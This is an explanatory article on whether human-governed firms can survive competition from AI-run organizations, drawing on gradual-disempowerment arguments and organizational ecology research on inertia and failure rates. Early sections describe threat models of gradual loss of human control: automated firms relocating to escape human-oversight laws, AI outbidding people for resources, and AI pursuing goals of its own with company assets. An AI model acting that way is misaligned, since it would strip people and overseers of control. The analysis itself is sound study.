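# Whether human institutions adapt fast enough to survive competition from AI-run organizations

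## The claim that AI-run organizations will displace human-governed ones

Companies, public agencies, universities and charities do most of the work of a modern economy. People make the main decisions in nearly all of them, even where artificial intelligence (AI) now writes the software or answers customers. Some researchers expect organizations to spread in which AI systems make most of the operating and strategic decisions, regardless of who owns the organization. These are usually called AI-run organizations, as opposed to human-governed ones.

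These researchers worry about competition between AI-run and human-governed organizations. If AI-run organizations turn out to be faster and cheaper, customers and investors will move to them, and people could lose control of the economy one firm at a time, without any AI system seizing power. "Gradual disempowerment" is the name for this step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states. The idea has reached general audiences. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". Whether it happens depends a good deal on how organizations change, fail and replace one another, which sociologists and economists were studying long before anyone worried about AI.

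### The argument from competition

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this claim. It argues that economies and states have broadly served people because neither could run without human labour. People sometimes influence the economy deliberately, by striking or boycotting, but they mostly do so unintentionally, by spending their wages, which shapes what firms make. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI labour replaces human labour, most income will no longer go to workers, and both kinds of influence will weaken.

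In their account, four pressures push firms in that direction. The most direct is competition between firms. Automation begins with routine tasks and moves upward until AI systems make better and faster decisions than managers about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. A company that keeps strict human oversight then operates more slowly than its competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with an imagined case in which automated suppliers respond in seconds and human suppliers in hours, and a chief executive who insists on human approval for major automated decisions sees her competitors close deals in minutes. In an earlier version of the idea, which Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published in 2023 as the "production web", fully automated companies also prefer to trade with each other, so the reward for delegating grows as more firms do it.

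The ease of copying AI systems adds to the competitive pressure. A human expert takes years to train and can't be duplicated, while a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and update all the copies together. Capital should therefore move toward firms that can grow this way. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that most people miss this because they picture one very clever assistant. He asks them to picture a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, with advantages that come from being digital and have little to do with raw intelligence.

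Employers of people must meet minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions, and the state taxes their workers' income. AI labour carries few equivalent costs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to exploit this gap faster than legislators close it. New laws may also be ineffective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* tells a story in which governments pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions, and the automated companies announce plans to move to jurisdictions with more favourable rules.

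The last pressure comes from the mere expectation of automation. Once a task looks automatable, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it, so investment goes into AI instead. Human skill then declines before AI has fully replaced it, which makes replacement more likely and more necessary. A firm that later wanted its human managers back might not find enough people who could do the job.

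In the summary of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues claim that those who resist these pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They are more cautious in the economic section, where they write that companies that keep strict oversight "would likely" suffer a significant disadvantage, "potentially" enough to make them uncompetitive. The support in that section is reasoning about incentives. It contains no failure rates, no estimate of how large an advantage AI-run firms would need, and no date by which the displacement should have happened.

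The paper describes two ways the process might end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, through share ownership or public payments, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford. The paper argues that rules limiting AI would probably serve mostly as stopgaps. The more economic value such rules give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and a country that holds back may become poorer and weaker than one that does not. Many of the critics' objections concern whether human owners would really lose control.

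### Degrees of AI management

Because almost every firm will use AI, the argument is about competition between firms where AI makes the decisions and firms where people do.

In a human-governed firm that uses AI, software may do most of the work by volume, but people still choose what the firm sells, whom it hires and when it borrows, and they can overrule the software.

A different case is a firm that AI manages for human owners. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who engages a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) instead of hiring a small human team. After her first instructions, they act without human oversight and only report back. This would be a smaller legal change than it sounds. Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that corporate law already encourages owners to hand control to managers, because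 a manager can respond to events that no instruction foresaw. Where a machine can compute the right decision, that reason for having a manager weakens, and the owners might delegate the monitoring to machines as well. Fagan adds that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion entirely, because circumstances change in ways nobody can compute beforehand. So far, experimenters have put AI agents in charge of little more than small shops.

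The owners of such a firm keep the profits, at least on paper, but it is less clear how much else they keep. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal vehicle called the "A-corp", an AI-run company with human owners, and allows that the AI may have goals of its own. If the company was doing well, its owner might rationally give the AI something like a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for those goals.

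A further step is a firm with no human decision-makers. Fagan's example is an email newsletter run by software that gathers the articles, sends them out, collects the subscriptions and pays the bills. The newsletter would keep running even if someone lost the record of who owned it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has legal personhood, and that the law recognizes the organization, not any autonomous system inside it. But it also cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2016 that existing company statutes might already let an algorithm direct a limited liability company, if the operating agreement gave legal effect to the algorithm's actions.

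It is hard to tell from outside where one degree of AI control ends and the next begins. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history that is explicitly not a forecast, workers consult AI in the late 2020s, and automated management spreads under human boards in the 2030s. By 2041 most new companies are essentially AI-run, though only a few have no human control even in theory. Most countries in the story still require human directors, so a register of company officers would show people in charge throughout, even as the directors increasingly turn to AI systems to do much of their work.

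### Survival, conversion, replacement

A human-governed organization, such as a freight company, may survive competition from AI-run rivals and stay under human control, either because its managers adopt AI tools but still make the decisions, or because its customers never cared much about speed. It may instead survive by conversion, handing its main decisions to AI while keeping its name, trucks and shareholders. Or it may fail and lose its customers to a rival.

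The people who make an organization's decisions keep that role only if it survives under human government. Conversion and replacement can both take decisions away from people, but replacement leaves a bankruptcy filing, while conversion may leave no public record. A country could therefore report an ordinary rate of business failure while most of its firms passed to AI management. Conversely, a wave of failures would not reduce human decision-making overall if people also ran the new firms.

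The word "displaced" in Kulveit and colleagues' claim is ambiguous. The preceding sentence concerns decision-makers "at all levels" who face pressure to reduce human involvement, so "displaced" could refer to a manager whose board dismisses her for refusing to delegate to AI, in which case the firm adopts AI and survives. It could also refer to the firm itself. The two readings require different evidence, and the history of business failure provides direct evidence only about the second.

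Conversion may also be more gradual than replacement. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI agents sort themselves into competing firms. In the model, human employment changes gradually when AI displaces workers inside mixed firms, but it can change suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones. These results concern employment, which is not the same as control, and the paper explicitly presents them as consequences of its assumptions, not forecasts.

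### Selection and adaptation

Organizational ecology, the statistical study of how populations of organizations are founded, change and die, has counted such changes more carefully than any other field. Its founding paper, *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (Hannan and Freeman, 1977), proposed looking at competition and selection among many organizations. Most scholars at the time instead explained organizations by how managers adjusted them to their surroundings. Hannan and Freeman borrowed models from population biology, and according to *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008), their guiding question was why there are so many kinds of organizations.

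In this vocabulary, a form is a kind of organization, such as the chain store, the labour union or the craft brewery. A population is the set of organizations that share a form and depend on the same resources, such as customers, capital or recruits. In *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, Carroll (1996) described his study of American brewing with Anand Swaminathan and counted 200 breweries operating in late 1989: 25 mass producers, 71 microbreweries and 104 brewpubs, which sell their beer where they make it.

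The mix of human-governed and AI-run organizations can change through selection, in which some organizations fail and others replace them, or through adaptation, in which existing organizations change themselves. Suppose a city has 100 accounting firms, all human-governed, and ten years later it has 40 human-governed firms and 60 AI-run ones. Selection would produce this result if 60 of the old firms closed and 60 AI-run firms opened, and adaptation would produce it if no firm closed but the partners in 60 of them handed their decisions to AI. The totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a record of each firm's founding, changes and end.

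Organizational ecologists have mostly favored selection over adaptation as the explanation for how populations of organizations change, mainly because of structural inertia, their term for organizations' resistance to change. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, give the classical position that this resistance is strong once an organization is founded, so populations change largely through foundings and dissolutions. The theory still allows for change within organizations. Haveman and David report that such change is common and has done harm on average, though it sometimes helps, for instance when firms diversify after a large shift in outside conditions.

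The claim about AI is, in these terms, largely a prediction about selection. It implies that human-governed organizations will die at a higher rate than they otherwise would, while AI-run ones multiply. Testing this requires knowing how often organizations die anyway, how long a new form usually takes to displace an old one, and how many incumbents change in time. Organizational ecologists have followed unions, newspapers, banks, insurers and many other populations over long periods, so there are figures to compare. These figures will not all support the same conclusion. Strong inertia, for example, would make conversion rarer but leave more organizations exposed to replacement.

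Their practice of counting even very small firms is also useful. The economist Victor Tremblay objected that microbreweries and mass producers were in different markets, because microbrewed beer was a different product, cost about twice as much and competed more with imports. Carroll replied that researchers who leave out a new form until it matters will miss how it became important. In the American car industry, he and Michael Hannan found 2,149 producers between 1885 and 1981, as well as over 3,000 failed attempts. Excluding firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would have left out Buick, Olds and Packard in their early days. Today's AI-run businesses are small and rather odd, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring them.

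### Rivals run by people

This record may not apply to AI-run organizations at all, because people ran every organization in it. When a chain store drove out an independent grocer, a different set of people took over the decisions. The failures that ecologists counted moved control from some people to others, so their figures cannot show what happens to human control when the winner has no human managers.

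The speed of past replacement may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI-run organizations could displace human-governed ones. Imas and colleagues observe that past machines had to operate inside human firms, whereas AI agents could form standalone organizations by coordinating directly with each other. Earlier newcomers had to hire and train scarce people, and their growth was limited by people's finite attention, the knowledge lost when work changed hands, and employees' concern for their own careers. Copies of one AI model might escape much of this, because they can pass on their entire working state and pursue a common objective. It is not yet known whether they will, and Imas and colleagues judge current models fairly poor at coordinating.

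But some of the obstacles that held newcomers back were external. In Carroll's account, a new form of organization faces rules written for other kinds of organization, and lenders, suppliers and customers who are wary because they do not yet understand it. An AI-run entrant faces the same obstacles for as long as its lenders, customers and regulators are human. In a production web, fewer and fewer of them would be. The historical record is therefore a better guide to the early stages of any displacement than to the late ones.

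## Why established organizations change slowly

A human-governed organization can avoid replacement if it changes in time, so the argument about AI depends partly on how fast established organizations can change. In organizational ecology, the standard explanation for their slowness is structural inertia theory, which Hannan and Freeman set out in their 1984 paper *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. They argued that the qualities that keep an organization alive also make it hard to change, and did not blame timid or foolish managers.

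### From reliability to inertia

Hannan and Freeman argued that a formal organization has two advantages over a looser group of capable people. It performs reliably, delivering the promised quality on time. It can also account for itself by documenting how it used its resources and which rules led to a decision. Customers and investors may value reliability above efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, give the example of Eastern Airlines, whose shuttle service guaranteed every passenger a seat. On June 12, 1961, the airline provided an aircraft for one passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight. It lost money on the trip but more than made up for it in publicity. Accountability matters most where a service is risky. A hospital must be able to show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures, even if the patient does not recover.

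Organizations that lack these qualities lose support and fail more often, so over time most surviving organizations have them. But to be reliable, an organization must do next year what it did this year, often with different people. Hannan and Freeman therefore held that it needs a structure that reproduces itself from day to day. Part of this continuity comes from standard routines. An accounting firm with a written audit procedure can lose a partner and still produce the same audit. The rest comes from staff and clients who treat the firm's way of working as the proper one.

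The routines that make an organization reliable also make it hard to change. Staff have learned them, some people's positions depend on them, and clients have arranged their own affairs around them. Selection for reliable organizations therefore also favours inert ones, even if nobody wants inertia itself. Routines build up with age, and formal roles and controls build up with size, so Hannan and Freeman expected old and large organizations to be the most inert. New organizations have fewer routines to obstruct change, but having fewer routines is also one reason they fail more often.

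### What holds organizations back

In their 1977 paper, Hannan and Freeman listed obstacles to change, some of them internal. A firm has sunk money into equipment and specialized staff that it cannot easily use for anything else. Its leaders see only part of what happens below them. Any reorganization moves resources between departments, and the departments that lose resources will fight it, while the benefits to the whole firm are uncertain and arrive later. Once people in a firm agree on how to do things, they also defend the arrangement on principle.

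Other obstacles are outside the organization. Laws and costs make it hard to enter or leave a market. Information about unfamiliar markets is expensive. Outsiders support an organization because of what it is, and they may withdraw that support if it becomes something else. A strategy that would be profitable for one firm may not be profitable once its competitors adopt it.

Hannan and Freeman defined an organization as inert when it reorganizes much more slowly than its conditions change. A hospital that takes four years to reorganize is adaptable enough if medicine and funding shift once in a generation, but inert if they shift every two years. An organization can therefore become inert simply because its surroundings start changing faster. If AI-run competitors revised their prices and products every week, human-governed firms would become more inert in this sense even if they were no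 slower than before.

### Core and periphery

The theory concerns four features of an organization that Hannan and Freeman called core: its stated goals, its forms of authority, its basic technology, and its marketing strategy, meaning broadly which customers it serves and how it attracts resources. They thought goals were the hardest to change and marketing strategy the easiest. Peripheral features, such as the organization chart or a joint venture with another firm, are easier and less dangerous to change.

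Professors at a university often change textbooks without objection. Replacing the university's liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extremely difficult, because the curriculum determines which departments get money and what kind of institution its members believe it to be.

By this standard, using AI to draft letters is a peripheral change, but letting AI decide whom to hire and what to sell changes a firm's form of authority and probably its technology. Converting an established firm into an AI-run one is therefore a core change, the kind Hannan and Freeman considered rare and dangerous.

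Hannan and Freeman expected that changing an organization's core features would raise its risk of failure because the change interrupts reliable performance. People have to learn new routines while still serving customers, and suppliers and clients have to build relationships with new counterparts. For a while, the organization lacks the reliability that had protected it, much like a new organization.

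In 1995 William Barnett and Glenn Carroll distinguished two effects of organizational change. The content effect comes from the difference between the old arrangement and the new one, and it may help or hurt. The process effect comes from the work of getting from one to the other, which they expected to do harm. Suppose a freight company replaces its dispatchers with an automated system. The new system may route trucks better for years, which is a content effect. During the first six months, though, deliveries may go missing and two large customers may leave, which is a process effect. The company could go bankrupt while installing a better system, so its managers might be right to refuse it if they doubted that the company would survive those six months.

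### How one change forces others

Hannan later came to think the list of four core features was a mistake. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003) call the restriction to those features unfounded and note that researchers had claimed a very wide variety of features as core despite it. They propose judging a change by how many further changes it sets off.

General Motors adopted its well-known decentralized structure in 1920. Alfred Sloan, who ran the company for many years, recalled that nobody could tell from the original plan which decisions would belong to the divisions and which to headquarters. The company had to work that out afterwards, revising its product policy, coordination methods and financial rules until they fitted the new structure.

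In the model, an organization consists of units, and some units set rules that others must follow. When a unit changes its rules, the current practice of each unit directly below it has probability *p* of breaking the new rules. Any unit in violation then adjusts, which may put units further down in violation, and the cascade continues until every unit conforms again. Some violations come as a surprise because a rule of the form "if this happens, do that" may go unused for so long that everyone forgets it, until a change elsewhere brings it into force.

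The expected number of forced changes that begin with unit *u* is

c(u) = p·n₁(u) + p²·n₂(u) + p³·n₃(u) + …

where n₁(u) is the number of units that *u* constrains directly, n₂(u) is the number of two-step paths leading down from it, and so on. Hannan and colleagues call this the unit's centrality. The average over all units is the organization's intricacy, *I*, which gives the expected length of a cascade when any unit is equally likely to start it.

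They work through three ways of arranging a head office and two departments. The last column of the table below uses *p* = 1/2 as an example.

| Arrangement | Forced changes if the head office changes | Intricacy | Intricacy when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office constrains both departments, which are independent of each other | 2p | 2p/3 | 0.33 |
| Head office constrains department A, which constrains department B | p + p² | (2p + p²)/3 | 0.42 |
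| Head office constrains both, and A also constrains B | 2p + p² | (3p + p²)/3 | 0.58 |

The third arrangement is the most troublesome because department B must adapt to both the head office and department A. By the time it has adapted to the head office, department A may have changed as well.

The other quantity in the model is viscosity, *v*, the average time a unit takes to correct a violation. Multiplying *v* by *I* gives the expected total time that units spend reorganizing. If each correction takes six months, units spend an average total of 2, 2.5 and 3.5 months per cascade in the three arrangements. These figures are small because there are only three units and many cascades stop immediately. A company with hundreds of interlocking departments would have far longer paths.

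Time spent reorganizing is dangerous because it leads an organization to miss opportunities. While managers attend to the new structure, customers go unanswered and production suffers. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying", a reference to early pilots who crashed because they were busy with a warning light. In the model, opportunities reach each unit at a steady rate, λ, and reorganization raises the chance of missing each one by *d*. A cascade therefore makes the organization miss an expected λ × *d* × *v* × *I* additional opportunities, where *v* is viscosity and *I* is intricacy. Missing more opportunities leaves the organization with fewer resources, which raises its hazard of failure, meaning its chance of failing per unit of time. The model's main theorem is therefore that a change in structure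 raises this hazard more in organizations with a higher product of intricacy and viscosity.

General Motors went through such a cascade and came to dominate its industry. Sloan attributed this partly to large mistakes by his competitors, including Henry Ford. Hannan and colleagues take this as a sign that reorganizing did harm General Motors, but that its rivals were suffering similar harm. The damage done by reorganizing, like that done by inertia, therefore depends on what competitors are doing.

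Hannan and colleagues deduced the theorem from stated assumptions and did not test it on data. Some of the assumptions are crude, such as that every unit is equally likely to start a change and that every unit takes the same average time to adjust. They adopted these for convenience and expected later work to relax them. The model gives a reason why two firms might make the same change with very different results. A chain of nearly independent shops could hand its purchasing to AI one shop at a time, while in an integrated manufacturer the same decision might disrupt design, production and finance together.

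### How a population grows more inert

*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) extends the argument from single organizations to whole populations. It proves that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations enter.

A population of organizations can become more rigid even if no single organization does. In an invented example, 50 accounting firms reorganize often and fail at 10% a year, while another 50 rarely reorganize and fail at 5% a year. After 20 years, about 6 of the first group and 18 of the second are left. Three quarters of the surviving firms are now the rigid kind, though no firm has become more rigid. Hannan and colleagues also find that this filtering is stronger where organizations are more intricate, and where their structure is more opaque, so that people inside cannot foresee the effects of a change.

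If the theorem holds, the established firms that meet AI-run competitors are survivors of conditions in which change was dangerous, and they may be badly suited to conditions in which staying the same is dangerous. In real industries, however, new firms keep entering, some with more flexible structures, so median rigidity need not rise.

### Testing the theory on airlines

The theory predicts that old and large organizations will change their core features less often, and that organizations that do change them will fail more often.

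Kelly and Amburgey tested this on American airlines, which seemed a good place to find inertia because passengers and regulators demand reliability. A federal board controlled which airlines could enter the industry and what they could charge from 1938 until deregulation in October 1978. The study covered 136 of the 178 certificated airlines from 1962 to 1985 and recorded four kinds of core change. An airline could go from carrying one product, such as passengers, to carrying several, or from several to one. Its parent company could diversify by buying other businesses or narrow by selling them. There were 89 such changes and 62 airline failures.

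Older airlines changed less, as Hannan and Freeman had predicted, although the effect was statistically significant for only two of the four kinds of change. Size made little difference. Deregulation did not increase core change, and it made changes at the level of the parent company less likely. None of the four kinds of change significantly affected an airline's risk of failure. Kelly and Amburgey concluded that the theory needed substantial modification.

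Kelly and Amburgey's result on failure is the most damaging to the theory, but their study covered 89 changes, only ten of one kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. As they acknowledge, it also left out many of the things airlines did after 1978, including hub-and-spoke routes, frequent flyer programmes and two-tier pay agreements.

The deregulation result is harder to interpret. Kelly and Amburgey had expected a sudden change in the environment to provoke more core change, and when it did not occur they counted that against the theory. But most airlines did not make a major change of strategy when forty years of regulation ended, and that is roughly what most people would mean by inertia. The airlines may also have had good reason not to change, since new opportunities in flying gave them less need to buy hotels.

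The study's most original finding was momentum, meaning that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, and usually less likely to make other kinds. Kelly and Amburgey therefore suggested a broader idea of inertia, in which an organization is inert if it keeps extending its past direction while conditions change, even if it is constantly reorganizing. Momentum might also lead a firm to put AI in charge without ever deciding to. A firm that has automated its billing and then its scheduling may find it natural to automate its purchasing as well.

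### Newspapers, savings banks and charities

Research on other populations has supported the theory more. In *Resetting the Clock*, Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose immediately, and so did its chance of making the same type of change again. Both effects then faded. The consequences also depended on when in a newspaper's life the change came. The title refers to the idea that change makes an organization as risky as a new one, so it has to rebuild its reliability.

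Many studies have found this jump followed by a decline, which is consistent with a process effect that wears off. But Hannan and colleagues suspect that the decline could come from the design of these studies. Their own model implies that the risk of failure keeps rising until the reorganization is over. A typical study records one change, such as a new product design, and measures time from that date. It omits the later changes and when the last of them ended, so it mixes organizations that are still in upheaval with others that have recovered.

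Heather Haveman studied whether change made California savings and loan associations, which lend mainly for housing, more likely to fail. Kelly and Amburgey report that in an early version of her study, three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no detectable effect. Scholars often count the published version, from 1992, among the studies that failed to confirm that change makes organizations more likely to fail. The lenders were going through what Haveman's subtitle called "fundamental environmental transformation", and staying the same may also have been dangerous.

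A 1986 study by Jitendra Singh and two colleagues found a similar split among voluntary organizations. Changing their sponsor or the area they served made organizations more likely to fail, but changing their structure or goals did not, even though goals were supposed to be the most dangerous thing to change. Organizations that replaced their chief executive, which the researchers classed as a peripheral change, were less likely to fail.

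### Does age slow change?

The evidence supports the prediction about age somewhat better than the prediction about failure. In the early tests that Singh and Lumsden review, American business periodicals changed less as they aged, and older health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee, took longer to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status. These conversions are perhaps the closest parallel in this literature to converting an organization to AI, since an existing organization kept operating while its basic purpose and ownership changed. But semiconductor companies drifted further from their original strategies with age, and Toronto day care centres showed no steady trend.

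In a study of Toronto social service organizations, every feature at first seemed to change more often as organizations got older. When the researchers also accounted for the time since the last change, core features appeared to change less often with age and peripheral ones more often. An old charity may thus keep the same sponsor for decades while redrawing its organization chart every few years.

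Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2014), measured the speed of change directly in 61 American biotechnology firms. They described each patent by the technical categories of the earlier patents it cited, then calculated how far each firm's collection of patents moved from one year to the next between 1987 and 1994. Comparing each firm only with itself at other ages, they found that this movement slowed as firms aged, up to about age 20, beyond which they had almost no data. Earlier work on the same firms had found that older firms took out more patents, but that these were closer to what the firm had already done.

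This result calls for caution. The measure averages over all of a firm's patents, including old ones that do not move, so one new invention changes the average less in a large collection. Le Mens and colleagues control for the number of patents and report that other measures of speed give the same result. They also assume that a firm's patents reflect its internal structure, which they find plausible for biotechnology but did not test.

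Their explanation starts with individual employees, who come to like what is familiar, get good at their current jobs, and persuade themselves that they chose well. They therefore oppose changes to arrangements they have lived with for a long time. In the model, the average employee's exposure to the firm's arrangements grows as the firm ages, even with steady staff turnover. Resistance then slows change, which lengthens exposure and produces more resistance. Even a brief pause in a firm's efforts to change leaves it slower afterwards than it would have been. But the speed of change need not fall to zero, and where turnover stays high, a firm may keep changing faster than its customers' tastes and never become obsolete.

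These studies provide fairly good evidence that organizations become slower to change their core features as they age, with exceptions. The evidence that changing those features is usually fatal is much weaker. Some changes raised the risk of failure, others did not, and among the newspapers the added risk passed. This matters for the claim that AI-run organizations will displace human-governed ones, because an incumbent that changes slowly but can survive the change may convert late instead of failing.

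None of the studies tested the change that matters most here, which is giving a chief executive's job to AI. The airline study covered only market strategy, and Kelly and Amburgey wrote that changes in goals, authority and technology still needed research. Replacing one chief executive with another is a poor proxy, because the new one has the same kind of authority as the old. Giving the job to AI would change who may decide, how staff can appeal and whom outsiders hold responsible.

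### Would AI-run organizations be inert too?

None of this research covers AI-run organizations, so whether they would be slow to change has to be inferred from the mechanisms in the theory.

Most of the external sources of inertia would still apply to AI-run organizations. A lease or a supply contract binds a company no matter who manages it. Regulators would still have to approve a new drug or insurance product. Customers would still want consistent service from month to month, and they might insist on it more strongly if they did not understand how a supplier was managed. If so, AI-run organizations would also face pressure to be reliable and accountable, and the survivors would be those that had settled into stable routines. An AI-run supplier that rewrote its terms every week would be hard to do business with, even if each new version was good.

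The internal sources of slow change look easier for an AI-run firm to escape. Software does not need months of retraining, and copies of one system have no careers or departments to protect. The mechanism Le Mens and colleagues propose might almost disappear. In their theory, replacing many members at once resets exposure and lets an organization change faster, and an AI-run firm could do this by switching to a new AI model overnight. But the new one might behave differently, and the firm could lose the reliability its customers were paying for. Internal politics might also return if a firm used several AI systems with different objectives.

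Under the cascade model, AI management would probably reduce a firm's viscosity much more than its intricacy. If an AI-run firm corrected each violation in six days instead of six months, it could be about thirty times as intricate as a human-governed firm and spend no more time reorganizing. It might well become more intricate, since designers would have less reason to keep its parts separate. Corrections that required a regulator's signature or a customer's consent would still have to wait for them. Forgotten rules could also be a problem, because although software can search every written policy before a change, much of what a trained AI system does follows no written policy.

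These differences would matter most to established companies that switch to AI late. General Motors was able to withstand its reorganization partly because its competitors were struggling with their own. If a company handed its decisions to AI when its rivals had been run that way from the start, it would have to work through the resulting cascade of changes while they carried on trading.

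## How often firms, public agencies and states fail

Organizations failed in large numbers long before AI, so showing that AI-run organizations are displacing human-governed ones requires knowing how many would have failed anyway. The normal failure rate is much higher for new shops than for states, and it depends heavily on how failure is defined.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a surviving organization will fail. Suppose 100 shops open, 20 close in the first year and 16 close in the second. Fewer shops closed in the second year, but the risk was the same, because 16 is 20% of the remaining 80. The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of the original group that survives to age t.

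If the hazard rate h stays constant, the survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

and half the group has gone after ln 2 / h years, the half-life. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, a half-life of ten years means a hazard rate of about 0.069 per year. Doubling the hazard cuts ten-year survival from 50% to 25%, and twenty-year survival from 25% to about 6%. If the hazard changes with age, the same formula works with the hazard added up from birth to age t in place of ht.

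Researchers can rarely follow a group of organizations until all of them have failed, so their estimates have to include the survivors. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate is the number of failures divided by the total years that all the organizations survived. For example, if four of ten firms fail after five years and the other six are still open after ten, there have been four failures in 80 firm-years, so the hazard is 0.05 per year and the half-life is about 14 years. Counting only the four failed firms would give a hazard of 0.2 per year and a half-life of about three and a half years.

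### How long new businesses last

The best official figures for the United States come from employers' unemployment insurance records. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives average survival between 1994 and 2022 for new businesses with employees. The last column below shows the constant hazard that would produce the drop in survival from one row to the next.

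| Years since opening | Share still open | Implied hazard per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% | 0.195 (since opening) |
| 5 | 49.2% | 0.106 |
| 10 | 33.9% | 0.074 |
| 15 | 25.5% | 0.057 |

The hazards are approximate, partly because only businesses that opened early in the period can have reached fifteen years. The hazard continues to fall after the fifteenth year. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that roughly one in five businesses reaches its twentieth year and around 13% reach their thirtieth, which implies an annual hazard of about 0.04 in the third decade.

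More recent businesses have done about the same. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, which uses the same official data up to March 2025, reports that 48.6% closed within five years and 65.3% within ten. The first-year closure rate rose slightly, from 21.5% the year before to 22.1%. This rate varies more by industry than by year. It was 28.4% in the information industry, compared with 14.3% in farming, forestry and fishing.

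The businesses that last tend to be the ones that grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* followed about 569,000 businesses until 2017. The 18% that survived had 56% as many jobs as the whole group had at the start. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) reports that businesses less than a year old make up 11% of all American businesses but employ only 3% of private-sector workers, while those born before March 1993 make up 14% and employ 38%. Most business failures therefore happen among small, young businesses, which employ relatively few people.

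### Does risk fall or rise with age?

The table suggests that businesses become less likely to fail as they age. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe predicted this in 1965 and called it the liability of newness. People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles and work with strangers, while customers and suppliers have no particular reason to trust it. These problems shrink with each year the organization survives. Studies of American factories and of newspapers in Argentina and Ireland found the pattern he predicted.

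In 1990, Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler found that few West German businesses failed immediately after their founding, because they were still living on their initial capital. Failure became more likely once the money had run down and it was clear which businesses could not support themselves. This pattern, in which the risk of failure rises for a while and then falls, is called the liability of adolescence.

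Two other theories predict that the risk of failure rises with age. According to the liability of senescence, an organization accumulates rules and stale relationships that make it less efficient, even if nothing changes around it. According to the liability of obsolescence, an organization may get better every year at what it was founded to do, but its specialized skills lose value as customers and technology change. The two are hard to tell apart in most data, because old organizations usually operate in surroundings that have changed. If obsolescence is the main cause, the faster change that AI might bring would be especially dangerous for old firms, whereas if senescence is, they would decline at much the same pace with or without AI competitors.

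Another possibility is that age makes no difference. *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years* (2020) lists this among the main hypotheses and matches each to a hazard curve, which is flat in this case. But the curve's shape alone cannot show whether age matters, because a falling hazard may only mean that the weaker firms have already failed. In the earlier example of 50 accounting firms failing at 10% a year and 50 failing at 5%, the combined failure rate falls from 7.5% to about 6.3% after twenty years, even though no firm has become safer.

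Size also confuses comparisons by age, because organizations that survive usually grow, and larger organizations fail less often. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan separated the effects of age and size in *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die* (1994), a study of state-chartered credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, in New York City from 1914 to 1990. Once they allowed for size, older credit unions were more likely to fail, so the old ones that looked safe were probably safe because they were big. Old, small credit unions were the most likely to fail, while young, small ones grew fastest.

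In the most extensive evidence on large companies, a company's chance of dying in a given year hardly depends on how long it has already survived. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies from a database of those listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, leaving out any that never reported sales. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped. The pattern held in every business sector they examined, and the typical half-life was about ten years.

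The estimated half-life was seven years when calculated only from companies that had died. Three methods that included companies still alive gave 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years, the last from a hazard of 0.058 per year. The database contains suspiciously few deaths before 1975, which suggests that it left out some early failures, but the results changed little when only the later years were used.

This is consistent with the falling hazard among new businesses, because a company that lists its shares has normally survived its most dangerous years already and has just raised money from investors. Daepp and colleagues found fewer deaths than expected in the first few years after listing, which fits the liability of adolescence. They also found that companies that were larger at the start lasted longer.

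The same constant hazard cannot apply to every company at every age. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are more than 200 years old. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest company in the world, lasted from 578 until it went into liquidation in 2006. Either a few companies have much lower hazards than the rest, or companies become less likely to fail when they are very old.

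### What counts as an exit

In that study, more companies "died" through mergers and acquisitions (45.1%) than through bankruptcy and liquidation combined (8%). Another 15.2% lost their listing, and 28% disappeared for reasons the database recorded only as "other".

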